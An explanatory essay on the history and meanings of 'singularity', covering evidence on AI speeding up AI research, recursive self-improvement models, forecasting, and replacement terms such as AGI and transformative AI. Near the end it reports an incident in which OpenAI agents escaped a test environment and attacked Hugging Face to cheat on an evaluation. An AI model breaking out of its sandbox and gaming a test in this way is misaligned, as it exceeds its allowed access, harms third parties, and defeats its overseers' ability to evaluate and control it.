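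Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch page, with data to September 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. So the public index sped up once and has risen at a nearly constant rate since. This is good evidence for the core claim, but it is mixed evidence for the strong one, because extending the earlier trend in early 2024 would have predicted only about half the progress that followed.

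### How much of the research AI does

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. That evidence has to come from inside AI companies, and most of it is self-reported.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is one example. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By Anthropic's count, Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other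 internal records, and used its own models to rate them.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this problem with code. Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code the company merges, again by its own count, but human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But AI may also greatly speed up work that it doesn't lead, so the index is consistent with either a large or a small acceleration.

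Staff surveys are not much better evidence. METR learned from informal Slack polls that employees with access to the newest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but it considered the polls very weak evidence. A twelvefold gain on 55 per cent of the work, with none on the rest, would only double the overall pace. In May, METR (2026) had found the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

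### Whether Anthropic has sped up

Anthropic has set a threshold of two years of progress in one year. By then, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

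METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This is very close to the August central estimate of just under two, even though the two findings sound contradictory.

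Other estimates appear in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*:

| Estimate | Speed-up | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Anthropic, self-reported |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Anthropic, self-reported |
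| Anthropic's version of the ECI, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| The same, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | METR |

The unreleased models make a large difference. The blog post notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* attributes much of that jump to larger or better pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, and says the gain in speed may be temporary. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to public benchmarks than other companies'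 are.

For the intelligence explosion, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its exact size. METR is confident that computing power for training did not grow faster than before, so it can't explain the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI's own work accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace has doubled, the remaining 20 per cent implies that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

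That is the most direct evidence so far that AI's work is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

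In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from September 2026, Naam read AI's results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. But those results are compatible with METR's estimate. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps them as an assistant and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, and a better assistant can save researchers a great deal of time even if it can't carry out a research project. Naam also rescaled the Mythos Preview score to match Epoch's public index and found a smaller jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that his rescaling contains an error, since at least one older model's score on his graph doesn't match the published one.

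### From a speed-up to an explosion

If AI doubled the pace of research once and then helped no further, progress would continue at the doubled pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI is enough to keep AI progress speeding up even if outside inputs, such as researchers or training compute, do not grow. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.

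Their basic model has two loops. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as engineers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. In one loop, past improvements make the next ones easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if

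s + c·r > 1

where s is the elasticity of the rate of improvement, A′, to A itself, c is the elasticity of AI's capabilities to A, and r is the elasticity of A′ to those capabilities. With s = 0.2, c = 0.5 and r = 1, the total is 0.7 and growth gradually slows in percentage terms. If AI became twice as useful to research, so that r = 2, the total would be 1.2 and growth would speed up.

The total plays the same role as φ in the equation X′ = gX^φ. If it stayed at 1.2 indefinitely, A would become infinite on a definite date, and the difference between a self-sustaining acceleration and an explosion would almost disappear. In practice the total can fall. For example, if training a model involves two steps that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating the resources needed for that step would make the whole process only twice as efficient. Cunningham and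 colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A shortage of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could end a growth spurt in the same way.

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate from existing data. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, roughly a year's progress on Epoch's figures, 9 per cent a point compounds to a 3.6-fold gain in productivity, compared with 8.1-fold at 15 per cent. On this estimate the loop is well short of the threshold, but they think it has been getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The 9 per cent figure depends on reported gains, so it is too high if engineers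 overrate the help they get.

METR's later finding of a twofold speed-up doesn't refute this. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes that outside inputs stay fixed, but Anthropic's computing power kept growing, even if no faster than before. For a clean test, a company would have to keep its staff and chips constant and see whether progress still sped up. No company is likely to do that, so Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would let outsiders estimate the links separately, including how fast algorithms improve, how companies divide their research spending and what share of technical advances AI produces.

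The speed of progress alone can mislead in either direction. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a reproduction number for AI that, much like Yudkowsky's k, compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. METR's twofold speed-up could therefore be temporary, and Naam's flat results don't show that the feedback is too weak.

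Good's argument also depends on a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can often grade. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, such as coding and parts of mathematics, but improves much more slowly at everything else. Such an acceleration could meet their condition without producing a machine that Good would have called ultraintelligent. Davidson and colleagues' larger loops, which run through chip design and factories, would require more than these narrow skills.

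### Forecasts and the event horizon

Forecasters disagree about AI and have often been wrong about it, which might look like evidence for the event horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it outdid the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

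The spread of these forecasts measures uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. It provides very little evidence about Vinge's claim, which is about whether anyone can predict what happens after superhuman minds exist.

The same is true of changes of mind. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts lengthened their timelines and then shortened them again within months. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and praised them as "alien tools" two months later. But people revise forecasts about elections and wars just as sharply when they get new information, so these reversals have to be compared with how unreliable long-term forecasts usually are.

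Many recent errors have also been underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Forecasters who consistently underestimate progress can correct for it by expecting faster change. Their mistake is the one Kurzweil blamed on the "intuitive linear" view, so it supports the accelerating-change claim better than the event-horizon claim.

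Some of the uncertainty comes from secrecy. Before November, outsiders couldn't have seen the scores of the unreleased models behind METR's estimate, but Anthropic's staff could. Those scores were over the horizon only in Bostrom's sense, which depends on who is looking. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". The experts disagreed about how likely such a surprise was, but they could describe it in advance and suggest preparations, so it was not unpredictable in Vinge's sense.

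A proper test would compare two sets of questions about events equally far in the future that are equally hard in other respects. Only one set would have answers that depend on the decisions of systems that far outperform people. Forecasters could be scored by the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If skilled forecasters scored 0.12 on the ordinary questions and 0.25 on the others, that would be evidence for an event horizon. Scores of 0.12 and 0.14 would support only the claim that prediction gets somewhat harder.

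Nobody can run the full test until strongly superhuman minds exist, but a smaller version is possible with systems that are superhuman at one thing. With a chess engine, the test would show a horizon if people had to predict only the engine's moves, but not if they had to predict only who would win.

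## Why superintelligence, AGI and transformative AI displaced the word

Researchers can run all of these tests without using the word "singularity", and many now avoid it. AISafety.info reports that people have used the term inconsistently, and that it has largely dropped out of use among people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what we want. They are more likely to talk about superintelligence, AGI or transformative AI. Ambiguity was one reason for the change, but some of these terms caught on for largely unrelated reasons.

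### Early proposals for a new name

Two of the commentators in Hanson's 1998 symposium wanted to replace the word. Peter McCluskey thought the idea did some good because it jolted people out of expecting progress in a straight line. But he worried that the word's mathematical associations encouraged apocalyptic thinking, and that people who should have expected an S-curve instead expected something more like a square wave, which jumps instantly from one level to another. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead.

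Vinge largely agreed. He wrote that "probably the greatest weakness" of his own word was the implication that something becomes infinite. He liked "the transcendence" but noted that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations. That was a serious drawback for an idea that critics already compared to a religion. "Transcension" had a different problem, because Sandberg was already using it for just one of his three versions of the singularity.

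Alexander Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon", meaning the limit of what human concepts can cover. He liked it because a horizon implies an observer, can be approached from many directions and keeps moving away. Bostrom had proposed "the horizon" a year earlier for similar reasons. Chislenko no longer expected a single moment when progress would become infinitely fast or break off unpredictably, and he thought the future was already unpredictable for most people.

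McCluskey wanted a better name for a period of very rapid change, while Chislenko wanted one for a limit on understanding. If everyone had adopted "Concept Horizon", they would still have needed another term for machines that design better machines. Vinge told the Extropians list that September that discussions of his idea had usually "spread out to things quite different". He kept the word "singularity" and restated his idea in two sentences.

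Sandberg reported in 2010 that some critics wanted to avoid the term altogether, and cited Tim Tyler. In his essay *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tyler accepts that technology is growing exponentially but objects to the name because exponential curves have no singularities. He is right about the curves, but Vinge's use of the word never depended on the curve having a singularity.

Tyler's *Against The Singularity* adds that nobody has used such a term for historical events before, and that it has "multiple contradictory meanings". The second objection is much stronger than the first. The first is weak because "revolution" meant the motion of the planets before it meant political upheaval.

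In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the Singularity*, a participant called Mez takes the mathematical objection further, arguing that the word means dividing by zero, so people should stop using it unless they are talking about something going to infinity. Sandberg found few people, if any, who believe in infinite progress, so almost no one would still use the word under this rule.

### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

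The Singularity Institute, the best-known organisation with the word in its name, dropped it in January 2013, mainly so that people would stop confusing the institute with Singularity University (MIRI, 2013). The university had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before, and the institute had also agreed to change its name.

The announcement says that staff and supporters had positive associations with the old name. In market research for the new one, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's activities can change. The institute therefore chose a name as general as those of most university departments, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which it thought suited a shift towards more technical research. The announcement doesn't mention the many meanings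 of "singularity".

The ambiguity of "singularity" probably contributed indirectly. Kurzweil had helped found Singularity University, and one of the institute's supporters recalled that people who knew the word immediately thought of him. But the institute's main concern was the intelligence explosion, which Muehlhauser and Salamon had already defended in 2012 without relying on Kurzweil's curves. A less ambiguous word would have made the two organisations easier to tell apart.

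### Bostrom's reasons

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave the fullest explanation for dropping the word. He wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura of techno-utopianism. Most of those meanings and associations were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred more precise terms.

Bostrom said he was interested in the related idea of an intelligence explosion, particularly the prospect of machine superintelligence. His book *Superintelligence* opens with Hanson's growth figures, but he does not rest his case on accelerating change. He places little weight on the figures and says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously doesn't depend on fitting curves to past growth. He had also doubted the strong claim about unpredictability, the event horizon meaning, since 1998.

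In 1997 he had still wanted to rescue the word by narrowing its meaning, but by 2014 he had given up.

"Superintelligence" refers to a level of ability, so it can describe the result of an intelligence explosion however that result comes about. Bostrom argued separately that the change would be quick. He compared AI progress to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station", the point where AI matches human ability. People can use his word without accepting that argument, because it would also apply to a system that took two centuries to build.

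Bostrom's term "superintelligence" is close in meaning to the Singularity Institute's definition of "singularity". The main difference is that "superintelligence" has no connection with black holes, infinity or Kurzweil's dates.

### Where "AGI" came from

"AGI" began as a replacement for "Real AI", the provisional title of a book Goertzel was preparing. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls that he knew the title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but soon decided it was better than the other suggestions. He and his co-editor used it as the title of the book, published in the mid-2000s, and he began using the term more widely.

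The editors wanted a name that would distinguish research aimed directly at general intelligence from ordinary AI research on particular tasks. People had previously called the goal "strong AI".

A few years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term before him. Gubrud had in mind military and industrial systems that could replace human brains in jobs such as running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He didn't think they had to be conscious or built like a brain.

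People now often ask when AGI will arrive where they might once have asked about the singularity, although "AGI" did not start out as a name for a turning point in history. These can be quite different questions. Kurzweil, for example, expected human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity around 2045.

AGI mainly requires breadth, which rules out a chess computer however well it plays. But people disagree about how broad and how good the system has to be. Suppose an AI matches the best professionals in 95 out of 100 office occupations and is hopeless at the other five. It counts as AGI if the term means being able to do most intellectual work, but not under the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter definition, which allows no such exceptions.

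### Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's employer, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and needed to decide which kinds of AI mattered for that purpose.

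Bostrom estimates that in early prehistory, humanity took about a million years to become productive enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after the agricultural revolution, the same growth took two centuries. Since the industrial revolution, the time has fallen to about ninety minutes.

The definition of transformative AI has the advantage of including dangerous or useful systems that don't resemble people. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that "AGI" and "human-level AI" both imply that we should mostly be concerned with systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. A narrower system could still change the world. *Transformative AI*, by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, explains that "AGI" and "superintelligence" refer to what an AI can do, whereas "transformative AI" refers to its effects, such as those on the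 economy, state power and international security.

The contrast is less clean in practice. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, a list of descriptions of which an AI needs to fit only one. The first concerns what AI systems can do. This makes sense, because nobody can observe an effect on the world until it has happened. If a laboratory finished an AI in 2036 and it had transformed the economy by 2070, people in 2036 could test its abilities but only guess whether it was transformative. Two identical systems might even differ in whether they were transformative, if one government banned its system and another put it to work everywhere.

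People also disagree about how large a change has to be to count as transformative. Some use the word for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, which is well below what Karnofsky had in mind. Open Philanthropy later published a short note explaining that it meant something extremely large, not what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution". Open Philanthropy had forecast at least a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would be developed by 2036, but someone who counts changes on the scale of electricity should give a higher figure.

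### One scenario under three definitions

Suppose engineers build several hundred specialised AI systems over the next sixty years. One designs enzymes, another plans mines and another manages power grids, but none can do anything outside its own field. Human engineers make all the improvements to these systems. By the end, food, energy and medicine are so cheap that most people no longer work for a living.

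| Term | What decides whether it applies | Does the scenario qualify? | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Level of ability across nearly all fields | No | How far above people the mind has to be |
| AGI | Breadth of ability | No | Which tasks count, and whose performance the AI has to match |
| Transformative AI | Effect on the world | Yes | How large the effect has to be, and how much of it AI has to cause |

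This scenario has no intelligence explosion, because none of the systems helps to build a better one. It also has no event horizon in Vinge's sense, because no superhuman mind is making decisions. Someone told only that "the singularity" took place in those sixty years would probably imagine something quite different, so the new terms are an improvement here.

They don't resolve every difficulty, though. If someone connects the specialists to a program that passes each job to the right one, the collection might do most of the intellectual work people can do. Whether it is then AGI depends on whether several hundred programs and the one that assigns their jobs count as one system.

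None of the definitions specifies a speed. Suppose a tenfold rise in income per person is comparable to the industrial revolution. An AI that raised incomes by 12 per cent a year would achieve this in about twenty years, and one that raised them by 1.2 per cent would take about two hundred. Both would be transformative, although the second rate would seem fairly ordinary to the people living through it. The definitions also don't specify whether the AI improves itself. People who argue about takeoff speeds therefore still have to explain what kind of takeoff they mean.

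### The return of "singularity"

Altman brought the word back to prominence in June 2025 with *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that contains all three claims. However, he relies mostly on accelerating change to describe how the singularity will feel. He writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", and that the singularity "happens bit by bit" because exponential progress always looks vertical ahead of us and flat behind us.

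That is true at every date on an exponential curve, as with Kurzweil's "knee", so by this standard someone in 1925 was also in the singularity. Altman's essay also uses the newer vocabulary, describing OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company".

In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He also said, "This is the moment," which is hard to reconcile with a singularity that happens bit by bit. Earlier that month, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X in reply to a post about recent advances in AI, including this incident.

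Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the test environment was only part of what a singularity would involve. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The agents were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Jackson's objection is a reasonable comment on the incident, but he was using yet another definition of "singularity", so he and Altman could agree on every fact about the incident and still disagree about whether the singularity had begun. None of the three claims requires an AI to escape human control. A machine could start an intelligence explosion by designing a better machine on its owners' instructions. An AI could also escape and survive on its own without being any better at AI research than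 the people who built it.

The article adds to the confusion by attributing to Kurzweil a stronger claim than he makes, that there will be an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. But Quiroz-Gutierrez notices a problem with Altman's version. If the singularity begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new AI capability as another sign that it has arrived.

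### Self-improvement, explosions and official "Super Intelligence"

In 2026, AI companies and economists have often used "recursive self-improvement" for the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Unlike "AGI" or "superintelligence", the phrase describes a process. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process "is starting to happen across the industry", and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues used the phrase in the title of their paper on the economics of AI research.

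The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" depends on how much of the work people do. Altman's "larval version" includes tools that help researchers find insights and build better AI. If that is enough, so is the work of the engineers in Kurzweil's 2004 example, who used computers to design better computers, and the phrase adds little to the core claim about accelerating change. If the AI has to do the work without people, the phrase is much closer to Good's idea, but by Anthropic's count none of its research had reached that stage by August.

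"Intelligence explosion" has also acquired several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses it for a period in which AI drives about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper's illustration compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into one decade, so that the first people walk on the moon in 1929 and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

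Its argument starts from the amount of research AI can do. Each year, the computing power for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold and the systems become about ten times more efficient to run, so the effective number of AI systems doing research could grow 25-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be about thirteen times larger by the end.

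This baseline estimate assumes that all the improvements go into running more copies at the same level of ability, so no machine has to be smarter than the one before. It is therefore closer to Solomonoff's growing community of researchers than to Good's chain of ever better designers, although the paper predicts that smarter models would make progress faster still. A decade of tenfold progress that then levelled off would be an intelligence explosion in this sense, but not in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

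Governments have adopted "superintelligence", usually as two words. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Four days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

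Neither official name commits anyone to any of the three claims. A company can appoint an auditor whether or not a superintelligence exists or could improve itself, and the two governments can evidently hold the same talks without using the same word. In these titles, "Super Intelligence" seems to mean the most advanced AI in general. However, the accord is based on the assumption that controls chosen now can affect what happens later, which nobody could know if the strong event-horizon claim were true.

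### The case for keeping the old word

Transpolitica admits that "the Singularity" is a confusing term, but keeps it because the concept could be the most important in human history. It defines the Singularity as an unprecedented break in history, set off by AI that is comprehensively more intelligent than people, with unpredictable results. None of the newer terms covers this combination. Someone who expects all of these conditions together has a good reason to want one word for them, as long as readers know which conditions it includes.

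In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for not tying the word to one author's definition. He said that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, and that he himself was asking about "Earth's Singularity", not Vinge's. On this view, the word refers to a real future event, so people can be wrong about the event and still be talking about the same thing.

Nobody can examine a singularity the way physicists examined atoms, so people can identify the event only by describing it, and their descriptions differ. If self-improving AI arrived in one decade and unpredictable change in another, we could not use Yudkowsky's approach to determine which had been Earth's singularity all along.

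The word "singularity" also has practical advantages. Most of the older literature uses it, and anyone who wants to understand Vinge or Kurzweil has to learn it. McCluskey was probably right that it makes people take the possibility of rapid change seriously, which a drier term like "transformative AI" may not do.

The replacement terms have become ambiguous too, so changing the word was not enough. Abandoning "singularity" helped mainly because writers such as Bostrom had to decide which of its meanings to defend. Writers who keep the word can get most of the same benefit by defining it first, but people rarely do that on podcasts or in posts on X.
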